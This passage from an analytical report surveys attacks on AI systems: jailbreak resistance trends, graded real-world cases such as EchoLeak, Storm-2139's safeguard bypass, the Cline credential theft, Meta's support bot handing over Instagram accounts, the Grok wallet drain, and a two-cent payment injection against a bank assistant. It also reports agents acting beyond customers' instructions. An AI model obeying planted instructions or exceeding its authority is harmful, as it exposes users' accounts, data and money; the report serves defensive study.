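An assistant that summarises emails, for example, needs permission to read them but not to send any. If the software around the model has no function for sending email, a planted instruction to forward private messages will fail, however it is worded. The attacker would have to find a flaw in the ordinary software, and programmers know much more about preventing those.

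Permissions that look reasonable on their own can be dangerous in combination. If an agent reads messages from strangers, has access to confidential files and can send data outside the company, an attacker who fools it can steal the files. Removing any one of these three abilities would block that theft. An operator could also split the work between two agents, so that the one that reads strangers' messages never sees the files. This works only if that agent can't pass the attacker's instructions to the other.

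Many useful agents do need to take risky actions, and operators can set narrower limits for them. For example, software could restrict an agent to payments of up to £500, made only to accounts that an employee has already approved. An injection that worked once in 100 attempts could be disastrous without these limits, but with them the attacker would gain at most £5 per attempt on average, and only if the money could reach an account they controlled.

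Such limits don't prevent an agent from misusing the permissions it has. GPT-Red, for example, got OpenAI's vending-machine agent to slash a price, which the agent had the authority to do. A minimum price in the software would have prevented this, but only if someone had thought to set one beforehand.

Operators can ask a person to approve each risky action, but this brings back the problem of false alarms, because someone who has approved hundreds of legitimate payments may not look closely at the next one. Strict limits also make an agent less useful, since much of its value comes from handling tasks that nobody anticipated. Such limits work best where an operator can describe the permitted actions precisely, as with payments to a fixed list of suppliers.

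### How much harder jailbreaking has become

The UK AI Security Institute works with AI developers to test their safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. But when they sought help with biological misuse from two leading models released six months apart, the later model took much more effort to jailbreak. An expert needed 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

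Part of this difference is because the expert could find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier model but needed a new jailbreak for the later one. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the work of discovering that weakness. Even so, an attacker who could once have copied a jailbreak now had to invent one, and the Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its expert.

Two models are not enough to establish a general trend, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute often found the same model much easier to jailbreak on other subjects. Davies said in his talk that, among the latest models from several companies, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. The Institute attributes the progress to extra layers of safeguards, including better refusal training, live monitoring and faster repair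 of universal jailbreaks. Since the strongest developers use all of these together, the times don't show how much each contributes.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

More capable models are not reliably more resistant to attack. The Institute compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from the 2025 agent competition, and found that differences in scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2$ = 0.097). This seems to conflict with Panfilov and colleagues' finding that attacks succeed less often as a target becomes more capable relative to its attacker.

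The two results can be reconciled. Panfilov and colleagues varied the ability of both the attacking models and the targets, so their formula mainly describes the effect of the gap in ability between them. The Institute compared targets using attacks written by people, and the targets' developers had put very different amounts of work into safeguards, which could easily hide a modest benefit from greater ability. An operator choosing a model should therefore look at how well its safeguards have held up under attack rather than rely on a high score on a general test.

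### Anthropic's release pause

In an essay on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model.

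In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers use and how they test them. Anthropic's filters could fall short of what a new model requires without having become any worse, because the one attack in 1,000 that a filter might miss can do more harm when the model is more capable. It is unclear from the explanation CyberScoop quotes whether the classifiers were missing too many attacks, refusing too many harmless requests, or both. Developers can usually reduce one of these errors by accepting more of the other, as the prototype that refused 44% of traffic showed. To reduce both, they need a filter that is better at telling attacks from ordinary use.

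## Attacks recorded outside the laboratory

Researchers, competitors and paid testers carried out most of the attacks described so far. The public knows much less about attacks by criminals, and news reports mix different kinds of evidence. A headline about an agent that leaked a company's files may describe a theft or a test in which a security firm attacked its own account.

### Four grades of evidence

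| Grade | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Researchers made an attack work, often on a test system | Whether anyone else would use it |
| Disclosed weakness | A product in service had a particular flaw | Whether anyone exploited the flaw |
| Observed attempt | Someone outside research tried an attack | Whether it worked |
| Loss | An attack harmed someone | How often the same thing happens unnoticed |

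The grades rank cases by how much evidence they provide about real attackers, not by how serious they are. A disclosed weakness that exposed millions of people can be more serious than a trivial loss. The case of the two commercial security products that researchers evaded in 2019 is graded as a disclosed weakness, and the masks and deepfakes that ID.me caught in 2020 are graded as observed attempts.

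Much of the news about AI agents concerns attacks demonstrated by researchers. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. This is good evidence that agents are easy to attack, but it is not evidence that anyone outside research was attacking them.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security staff therefore give adversarial machine learning a low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples.

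Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a cybersecurity company's detector for phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which human experts then had to check. The researchers found that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. A small subset of the rest contained tricks that have been around for decades. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) lists blurring, cropping and misspelling among these tricks.

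This sample could easily have missed the best attacks, because it contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. An attacker who uses gradients would aim for a page that the detector accepts with high confidence, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF files in 2013, and such a page would never have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

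Their argument about the effort an attack takes is stronger. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, and the early ones blocked large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. Few messages reached the last layer, where deep learning was most useful. Verdicts also came after a delay, so spammers could not easily tell what had caused them. An attacker with a perfect adversarial example for the last layer would still have had to get past the other three.

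Apruzzese and colleagues also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thought that computing an adversarial example took little effort compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with nothing obvious in common.

A 2021 contest shows that the number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's method because it was faster, even though it took more queries.

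Later work on classifiers supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) found that some attackers leave out the logo, which is enough to defeat detectors that recognise brands by their logos. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues the same about network intrusion detectors, which are not designed to answer outsiders' queries. However, it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no real attacker has used gradients, so it adds an argument but no new evidence.

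### Planted instructions on the web

For language models, the most systematic evidence about ordinary attackers comes from a search of the public web that Google described in April 2026. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each, for phrases typical of prompt injections. It then used its Gemini model to classify each one by purpose and had people check the results.

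Many of Google's first matches were articles about prompt injection. Most of the genuine injections were pranks, requests to summarise the page in a certain way, or attempts to make assistants recommend a business or to keep agents away. A small number aimed to steal data, and several pages carried commands meant to delete the files on a reader's computer. These attacks were crude, and most looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google found no significant use of the more advanced attacks researchers published in 2025.

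The attacks found are crude partly because of the search method. A search that starts from familiar phrases will find unoriginal attacks and miss those in new wording. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and all private email, and an attacker targeting a particular victim would be more likely to use email.

Google also found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no count, so the rise could represent a few pages or many.

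Later reports suggest that attackers have become more interested in money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes attempts observed by the security company Zscaler, which found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way, which is evidence of preparation but not of an attempted attack.

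### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an email from an outsider could make Copilot send confidential data back to the sender, without the recipient clicking on anything. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack got past several protections, including Microsoft's filter for catching prompt injections.

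Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and published an advisory on 11 June 2025, about five months after the discovery. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both scores describe what an attacker could have done. Microsoft said it knew of no customers who had been attacked through the flaw.

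EchoLeak was therefore a disclosed weakness with no known victim. The 2025 paper's full title calls it a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate only in the sense that the product was real. Microsoft's statement deserves some weight because the company runs the service and can examine its records, though it also had an obvious interest in the answer.

### Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for an alleged criminal network that sold access to generative AI services. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says that members collected customers' login credentials exposed online, used them to get into the customers' accounts, and developed tools to bypass the services' safeguards. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reports that they sold access together with instructions for making illicit images, including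 intimate images of celebrities without their consent.

Microsoft discovered the scheme in July 2024, according to the cybersecurity news site teiss, which adds that the group seems to have targeted other AI providers too. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* reports that the company sued under seal in December 2024 and that the court made the case public in mid-January 2025. Court orders allowed Microsoft to seize a website connected to the group, The Record reports. In February, Microsoft named four developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators.

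This case counts as a loss because the scheme misused customers' accounts and harmed the people in the images. The details are still Microsoft's allegations, and the orders came at an early stage of the lawsuit. The only part of the scheme that attacked a model was the jailbreaking used to bypass its safeguards, and the people who bought access didn't need to know how to do it. Using stolen credentials was ordinary intrusion. Microsoft's amended complaint relies on general laws against computer fraud, circumvention of copyright protection and trademark misuse.

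### Three losses in 2026

Cline makes a coding agent that many programmers use. In December 2025 it set up another agent, based on Claude, to sort problem reports submitted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone could submit a report, and this agent could run commands. On 1 January 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan warned Cline that an attacker could exploit this setup to steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

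Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the company did nothing about the warning until Khan published it on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong credential when it tried to cancel the exposed one. On 17 February someone used the exposed credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed available for about eight hours. The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, without users' consent. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken users' data.

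Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads of the tainted release. Some were probably automatic, so fewer people may have been affected. Cline has since replaced its long-lived publishing credentials and now tests whether cancelled credentials have stopped working.

Cline's account explains how a prompt injection could have exposed the credential, but doesn't establish that one did. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the theft to a problem report with an injection in its title. If that is right, the case went through every grade of evidence in under seven weeks. Khan had demonstrated the attack on a copy of Cline's system, and someone else exploited the weakness and caused a loss.

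In March 2026 Meta introduced an AI assistant to help people with their accounts. Attackers told it they were locked out of other people's Instagram accounts, and it gave them access. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) says the attacks had been going on for months before Meta released an emergency fix. At the end of May, instructions for the attack spread on Telegram, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported, and pro-Iranian images appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official.

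Meta announced a fix on a Monday, but more users reported losing their accounts the next day, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. *Hackers Gained Access to Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI* (Cawley, 2026) puts the total at tens of thousands of accounts, far more than the handful of victims named in the press. The attackers hardly had to trick the model, which had the authority to change accounts. Ordinary software that checked who owned each account would have stopped the attack, however persuasive the request was.

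The third case involved Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, an agent that handles cryptocurrency. In May 2026 an attacker used a message on the social network X to make the two agents transfer three billion tokens out of a wallet linked to Grok. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, which was controlled entirely through Grok's account on X. About 80% of the money came back, and the rest is in dispute.

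### What attackers automate

None of the three losses is known to have required an automated search for an attack, let alone gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote mainly about classifiers, but their claim that simple means suffice has held up well for agents. Automation has made sophisticated attacks easier, but an attacker gains nothing from an automated search if a plain request works. Such searches may become more useful as operators fix the easily exploited weaknesses.

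The automation in these cases mostly helped attackers spread or repeat an attack. Storm-2139's developers built their method into tools for others to use. Google found one elaborate injection meant to promote a business, which marketing software had apparently generated and inserted into a page. Both cases fit Berlin's remark that the tool is the expensive part. Language models can now write varied text for such a tool at little cost.

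GAO described a laboratory in which AI agents refined malicious code against several security products. This is the closest case to an automated search by a real attacker, but it is unclear how many of the products used a trained model.

Published cases would be slow to show a shift from manual to automated attacks. An attacker who searches for a working input on a surrogate model sends the target only the finished input. An operator who finds that input in the logs may be unable to tell whether a person wrote it in five minutes or a machine found it after thousands of attempts.

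### Why so few attacks come to light

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot gets what they wanted and has no reason to report it, and a company that loses data may have good reasons to keep quiet. In 2026 the security consultant David Kennedy said on CNN that he was responding to a breach in which AI agents had stolen data from a customer and encrypted its files within 14 minutes. The company took about four and a half hours to notice. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA* notes that neither the company's name nor the flaw is public. AI was the attacker's tool in this case, not the target, but a company whose own model was successfully attacked would have the same reasons to keep quiet.

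Other victims may never notice an attack. ShadowLeak, a flaw that researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, could have let an attacker make ChatGPT's research agent send out data from a user's mailbox. The data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and employer might have had no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there is no public evidence of victims. Storm-2139's misuse was also hard to spot because it came from legitimate customers' accounts.

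Operators can detect some attacks by looking for patterns across queries. Eykholt and colleagues ran sets of 100 black-box attacks on an image classifier. Without monitoring, every attack succeeded. A monitor that compared each query with recent ones and raised an alert if two were nearly alike caught 76 of 100 attacks on an ordinary model and 87 of 100 on one that had undergone adversarial training. An attacker could evade the monitor by mixing in enough harmless queries, but this would slow the attack. The test had only one user at a time, whereas a real service has to find the attacker among many.

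The monitor works because a numerical search needs many similar queries. It would not have helped Meta, where one request in plain language could be enough for an attack and people who really are locked out of their accounts make much the same request.

### What databases and reporting laws capture

MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue that includes the two research cases from 2019, lists real attacks alongside exercises. Eykholt and colleagues reviewed four of its cases. In three, researchers had found an exposed system or tested a product. The fourth was a real fraud, in which two people in China used photographs and a deepfake app to get past a face check and issue fake tax invoices. The catalogue shows what kinds of attack are possible, but readers can't infer from the number of entries how often criminals use them.

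The AI Incident Database depends on what others publish. Its entry on Cline, *Incident 1680*, draws on five reports, including Cline's own. The editors group later incidents of the same kind under the first as "variants", so a single entry could represent one attack or many. Apruzzese and colleagues found no adversarial examples in the database, which shows only that nobody had publicly reported any.

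The OECD runs a monitor that collects news and uses AI to summarise it, which is quick but not very precise. Its page on the Grok wallet gives the loss as $150,000 to $200,000 in one paragraph and $155,000 to $180,000 in the next.

Reporting duties apply mainly to particular kinds of harm. EU law has required organisations to report most serious breaches of personal data since 2018, whatever the cause. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Spain's data protection agency disclosed the country's first breach carried out by an AI agent. The same duty would apply if an agent leaked customers' records after reading a planted instruction and the company noticed. It would not cover a failed attempt or a theft of money that exposed no personal data.

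The newest laws deal specifically with AI, but their scope is narrow. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. California's definition includes death or injury caused by stolen model parameters or by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The duty falls on the model's developer, so a company that builds an assistant on someone else's model does not have to report. On the published facts, EchoLeak, Storm-2139 and the three losses in 2026 would not have met California's definition.

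## How attacks reach the models that banks use

bunq, a digital bank in Amsterdam with about 20 million customers, uses machine learning at most of the points where strangers can reach it. According to NVIDIA's *Digital Bank Debunks Financial Fraud With Generative AI*, it uses models to detect fraud and spot fake identity documents, and an assistant called Finn answers customers' questions. Many banks also score loan applications with models, and some give their staff assistants that read documents or carry out tasks. These models differ in who supplies their input, what an attacker learns from each attempt and what success is worth.

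| Model | Who supplies the input | What the attacker sees | What success is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | Whoever makes the payment, with account history from the bank | Approved or declined, usually within seconds | The payment, repeated until someone notices |
| Credit scoring | The applicant and credit bureaus | An offer or a refusal | The loan |
| Face and voice checks | Whoever is at the camera or on the phone | Pass or fail | Control of an account, or a new one in a false name |
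| Customer assistant | The customer, and anyone whose text reaches the customer's account | An outsider usually sees nothing | A password or payment from a customer who trusts the assistant |
| Internal assistant or agent | Staff, and anyone who sends them documents | Usually nothing until data or money arrives | Whatever the agent can read or pay |

An outsider who plants text for a bank's assistant to read gets little feedback from the victim's account, but can often open an account at the same bank and practise there.

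### Payments are not photographs

Someone attacking an image classifier can freely change every pixel a little, and the result is still a photograph. In a payment record, each field has a meaning that limits how an attacker can change it. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi et al., 2026) points out that an amount has to be positive and that a card can't be partly Visa and partly Mastercard. A bank can reject an impossible record before it reaches any model. An attacker also can't change some fields, such as credit-bureau records, the account's history and the bank's internal risk scores.

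Changing the inputs to a bank's model costs attackers money too. Someone has to make real purchases to make an account's history look more respectable, and a thief who keeps each payment small to avoid attention steals less each time. Attackers also get few chances to query the model, because a bank that declines a suspicious payment may block the card.

A bank finds out late whether its models were right. It may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the cardholder complains, and that a loan was bad only when the borrower stops paying, perhaps years later. Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the best remedy for attacks on spam filters, but a lender can't retrain on defaults that haven't happened yet.

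Zeng and colleagues cite $33.41 billion in worldwide losses from card fraud in 2024. That total covers every kind of card fraud, so it doesn't measure how much criminals took by deliberately fooling a model.

### Adding purchases to a history

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt to attack bank models under realistic limits. Some of the team worked at the AI laboratory of Sber, a Russian bank. The team used customers' transaction histories from three financial institutions to train neural networks to predict customers' ages, whether they would leave the bank and whether they would default on a loan. An attacker would gain little from fooling any of these models except the loan model.

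A customer can't edit past payments but can make new ones, so the researchers' most realistic attacks only added purchases to the end of a transaction history. The attacker had no access to the bank's model and practised on a surrogate model trained on other customers' records. The average history in the loan data had 268 transactions, and the strongest of these attacks added six.

| What the attacker practised on | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
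|---|---|---|
| The bank's own model (white-box) | 86% | 14% |
| A surrogate of the same type | 86% | 44% |
| A surrogate of a different type | 88% | 64% |

An accuracy of 44% on a yes-or-no question is worse than tossing a coin. But the attack was much less effective when the surrogate was a different type of network from the target, so a bank is somewhat safer if outsiders don't know what kind of model it uses.

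The purchases could be cheap. In a separate test on one of the age models, Fursov and colleagues varied the limit on the amount spent from 300 to 100,000 and found no consistent effect, because the model relied far more on the type of merchant than on the price. A bank can't count on the cost of the extra purchases to deter anyone who wants a large loan.

The attack was also easy to spot. Its gradient search repeatedly selected from a few types of merchant, and a separate detector distinguished the altered loan histories from real ones almost perfectly. The detector failed on one attack in the set, scoring 42%, but that attack replaced purchases in the middle of a history, which a customer can't normally do.

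The detector's results are encouraging for banks, but the test had limitations. The researchers trained the detector on the same attacks it had to catch, and nobody tried to evade the detector and the loan model at the same time. Half of the histories in the test were altered, but hardly any would be in a real bank, so most of the detector's alerts there could be false.

Later work has extended the attacks to card fraud detection. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that models trained on real card transactions are vulnerable to black-box attacks and to attacks transferred from another model.

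### How the test changes the answer

Many tests of financial models have borrowed their attacks from image research, and Zeng and colleagues show how misleading the results can be. One of their four datasets comes from Lending Club, a US lending company. Each record includes the loan amount $L$, the monthly interest rate $r$, the term in months $t$ and the monthly instalment, which has to equal

$$\frac{L\,r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t-1}.$$

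A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of about $332. If an attack slightly changes the instalment but not the amount, term or rate, the record becomes inconsistent.

Zeng and colleagues attacked the same neural networks in three ways. First, they ignored such rules during the attack and discarded the invalid records afterwards. Then they corrected each record at every step of the attack to keep to the formula or name a single type of card. Finally, they also froze the fields that an outsider can't change. A borrower could alter the amount requested or the stated income, for example, but not a credit-bureau record. The table gives the number of valid records that changed the model's decision, averaged over three runs.

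| Method | Loans | Online payments |
|---|---|---|
| Discard invalid records afterwards | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Correct records during the attack | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Also freeze fields outsiders can't change | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

The last method changed the model's decision on roughly one in ten of the about 26,800 loans in the test set. A lender that used only the first method would conclude that its loan model was almost immune to attack.

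Restricting the attacker raised the number of valid successful changes for loans. With corrections alone, 73% of the successful changes were valid, which implies about 2,830 successes in all, almost exactly as many as with the frozen fields. So the attacker succeeded about as often without changing the bureau records, and no longer made records inconsistent. Apparently the fields that borrowers control were enough to change the model's decision. The payment model relied much more on fields that outsiders can't reach, and freezing those fields removed nearly all the successful attacks. A bank could therefore learn a good deal about its exposure by checking how far its models depend on information that applicants supply and nobody verifies.

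The loan figure overstates what a dishonest borrower could achieve because it counts every changed verdict, including good loans that the attack made look bad, which no applicant would want. The loan model was also already weak. Zeng and colleagues scored how well each model ranked bad cases above good ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking of these loans scores about 0.2. The loan model scored 0.308 before the attack and 0.105 after it.

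Adversarial training raised the score under attack to 0.316, slightly higher than the undefended model's score without an attack. The training used the same basic attack as the test, so a different one might do more damage. Zeng and colleagues also tried trimming extreme input values, which did not help the loan model and made the payment model worse. That isn't surprising, since the attack could move each numerical field by only a tenth of its standard deviation, which seldom makes a value extreme.

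Nobody can convert that limit directly into money, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. A borrower might change their reported income by a tenth of a standard deviation with one false statement, but would need cash to make the same change in a real account balance.

The largest gap is in the evidence on gradient-boosted trees, which banks commonly use for this work. These models combine the results of many small decision trees and have no gradient for the main attack to follow. Zeng and colleagues tested them with a black-box search, but only in its unrestricted form, with or without throwing out the invalid records afterwards. On the online payments, the neural network was the most robust of three models before they removed the invalid records and the least robust afterwards. These results give little evidence of how a bank's tree model would fare against someone who kept every record valid.

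### Faces and voices

A face or voice check compares a new sample with a stored one, such as a passport photograph, and accepts the person if the two are similar enough. The bank sets the threshold for similarity. A threshold that is too low lets impostors in, and one that is too high turns away customers with a new beard or a bad cold.

In a face or voice check, the attacker supplies the sample, which may be a mask, a deepfake or a cloned voice, and learns only whether it passed. The attacker can keep trying unless the bank limits attempts or notices that the same device is presenting many different faces. Some attackers bypass the camera and feed a prepared video into the app. A better face-matching model may not help, because the face in the video can be an excellent match. The bank has to verify that the video came from a live camera.

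The attempts that ID.me caught show that many people will try to fool a face check when unemployment benefits are at stake. The tax-invoice fraud in China shows that deepfakes have beaten a face check in actual use. A bank can't learn from either case what share of impostors gets through, and it needs that figure to decide how much to rely on a face check.

The best-publicised losses from impersonation are often irrelevant to how attacks reach banks' models. *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a loss of nearly €100 million after a bank chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer. The scam fooled a person rather than a model. General fraud statistics can be irrelevant for the same reason. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* cites $12.5 billion in fraud losses reported by US consumers in 2024, including $5.7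 billion from investment scams, in which victims usually send the money themselves.

### A two-cent transfer

A bank's assistant reads text written by outsiders whenever it looks at a customer's transactions, because the sender of a transfer writes its description. Vissers and Van hamme's *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (April 2026) describes what an attacker could do with this. Their security firm, Blue41, tested the assistant with bunq's cooperation.

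The attacker sends the victim €0.02 and puts an indirect prompt injection in the payment description. The injection takes effect when the victim asks the assistant in the bank's app about recent transactions. The assistant fetches the records, and its language model, which receives instructions and data in one stream, follows the attacker's text. In the demonstration, the assistant showed the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to confirm their identity again. The message appeared inside the bank's app and could mention real transactions, so it would have been far more convincing than an ordinary phishing email.

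bunq had filters in place. They caught a crude injection with high confidence, but a more careful one looked like an ordinary transaction description when read by itself. It became harmful only when the assistant combined it with the customer's question and the rest of the account data, which the filter did not take into account.

Blue41 and bunq discussed several remedies: giving the assistant fewer descriptions written by outsiders, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in the assistant's replies and watching for unusual behaviour. Vissers and Van hamme say that the two companies then confirmed that bunq's changes had fixed the problem, but they do not say which remedies bunq chose. Restricting links looks the most dependable, because ordinary software can do it however the attacker words the text, and a phishing message is much less useful without a link. A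 bank could also have ordinary software display the list of transactions, so that the language model never needs to read the descriptions for such a simple request.

Sending €0.02 to each of 10,000 customers would cost €200. The attacker would also need the customers' account details and an account to send from, and thousands of tiny transfers with similar descriptions might attract attention. Only customers who then asked the assistant a suitable question would see the message. These obstacles would matter less to an attacker targeting a few wealthy customers.

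The evidence for this case comes almost entirely from Blue41, which sells software for monitoring AI assistants and ends its account by explaining why banks need it. A later version of Blue41's page replaces bunq's name with "a leading European bank". bunq does not appear to have commented publicly on the weakness. bunq (2025) announced an upgraded Finn four months before the disclosure, saying it worked in 38 languages and had answered millions of queries.

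It is also unclear which language model Finn was running on when Blue41's injection worked. NVIDIA describes Finn as running on the bank's own model, while Anthropic's *bunq builds intelligent banking assistant Finn with Claude* says that bunq chose Claude after extensive comparisons. If other banks use the same model, the injection might work there too, though probably not reliably.

### A second bank assistant

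Another team found a similar weakness at a bank it doesn't name, which makes Blue41's finding easier to believe. In *Banking AI XSS* (2026), the security firm Positive Security describes trying out the new assistant on its own business account. Outsiders could get text to the assistant through an invoice that a customer uploaded or, as at bunq, through payment references.

The possible damage was greater because the bank's website treated the assistant's replies as web code instead of plain text. An attacker could therefore run a program in the customer's logged-in session, and only the bank's second login step would have kept them from emptying the account. In the demonstration by bank transfer, the researchers repeated some of the planted instructions in their own question to the assistant, so they did not quite show that the transfers alone would have been enough.

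Positive Security reported the problem on 13 July 2026. The bank at first took it for a flaw that customers could exploit only against themselves. It acknowledged the report on 15 July and said about two and a half hours later that the problem should be fixed. The website now displays the assistant's replies as text, which web programmers have known how to do for decades. This should prevent that particular consequence, but it doesn't stop anyone from fooling the language model.

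Both cases are disclosed weaknesses, and neither firm reports a victim. If criminals use this route, some of the cost may fall on the bank. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse customers up to £85,000 if they are tricked into sending money, according to Callsign, which sells identity checks to banks.

### Agents that can pay

During Positive Security's tests, the bank's system automatically passed one conversation to a support employee. If the staff software had also treated the text as web code, the attack might have spread into the bank's internal systems, but the researchers did not test this. Attackers can also reach internal assistants through files from outside the bank. A loan officer's assistant reads documents from applicants, and an accounts assistant reads invoices from suppliers. EchoLeak showed that an outside email could make an office assistant act against the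 interests of the company using it.

*APort Vault* (2026) is the published test that most closely resembles an attack on a bank's own payment agent. Its organisers put an agent in charge of money at a "live agentic bank", gave it rules on where the money could go, and offered the public a share of $6,500 for persuading it to break them. They received 4,371 attempts from 1,128 sessions, nearly 98% of them in the first week.

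The organisers then replayed these attacks on 14 models from eight developers, using the same models, prompts and tools in two arrangements. In one, the model's request to move money went straight through. In the other, ordinary software first checked the request against a fixed policy. Most published tests measure only whether a model asks for a forbidden payment. This design can also measure whether the payment goes through, which is what a bank mainly wants to know. But replayed attacks can't adapt to a new target, and criminals attacking a real bank would stand to gain much more than $6,500.

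An agent can also lose money to a dishonest seller who doesn't use prompt injection. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of whom set traps. Nine of the models fell for at least one trap. Double charges and quotes above the list price accounted for 79% of these incidents. Three models completed 79 of the 80 tasks without a payment or budget error, so the traps were avoidable.

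Chen and colleagues also estimated that the agents wasted between $21.00 (Claude Fable 5.2) and $70.80 (GPT-6 Luna) of each $100. Half of the assumed spending went to research questions using live data, where a mediocre answer counted as partly wasted money, so these figures do not measure losses to fraud.

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) explains why such losses are hard to prevent. A seller may have the right web address and payment details, deliver what it promised and still charge too much. Identity checks can't catch this, and six of the 20 types of fraud in the benchmark involve sellers who are who they claim to be. Human review is too expensive for small payments. The median payment in the data was $0.007, and having a person review it would cost about a dollar, or 143 times as much. A bank would have to rely on automatic limits and have people review only unusual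 patterns or large totals.

Both teams work for companies in this business, BlockRun and Gordon AI, and an overcharge in such a benchmark isn't necessarily an attack on a model. Tests by the security company Zscaler are more directly relevant. According to Callsign, Zscaler had found websites with hidden text aimed at agents, and it also tried to manipulate 26 models under controlled conditions and got four of them to make payments.

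### Customers' own agents

Some bank customers now give an AI agent their username and password so that it can log in for them. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that major US banks were detecting such agents in customers' accounts, and that some of the agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of the customer's instructions. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* also reported that banks had detected such agents.

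Most activity by AI agents in customers' accounts is not an attack, because the customer has chosen the agent and given it permission, and nobody is trying to make a model misbehave. However, it breaks most banks' rules, which require people to log in to their own accounts. An odd transaction does not prove that anyone has tampered with the agent, because the agent may have misunderstood a request.

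A customer's agent exposes the bank because an attacker can use it at any time. If the agent reads a web page with planted instructions and sends money to a stranger, the attacker has taken money from a bank account without attacking any of the bank's systems. The bank would see the right password and, quite possibly, the customer's usual device. It has no control over which model the customer uses, what the agent reads or what safeguards the agent has.

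The accounts of agents acting on their own are weaker evidence than the rest. They come from unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. Bank executives also told Mills that they struggled to tell agents apart and to know whether an agent had the customer's permission. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports a survey by Darwinium, a fraud-prevention company, which found that 52% of banks couldn't distinguish good agent traffic from bad, compared with about 40% across industries.

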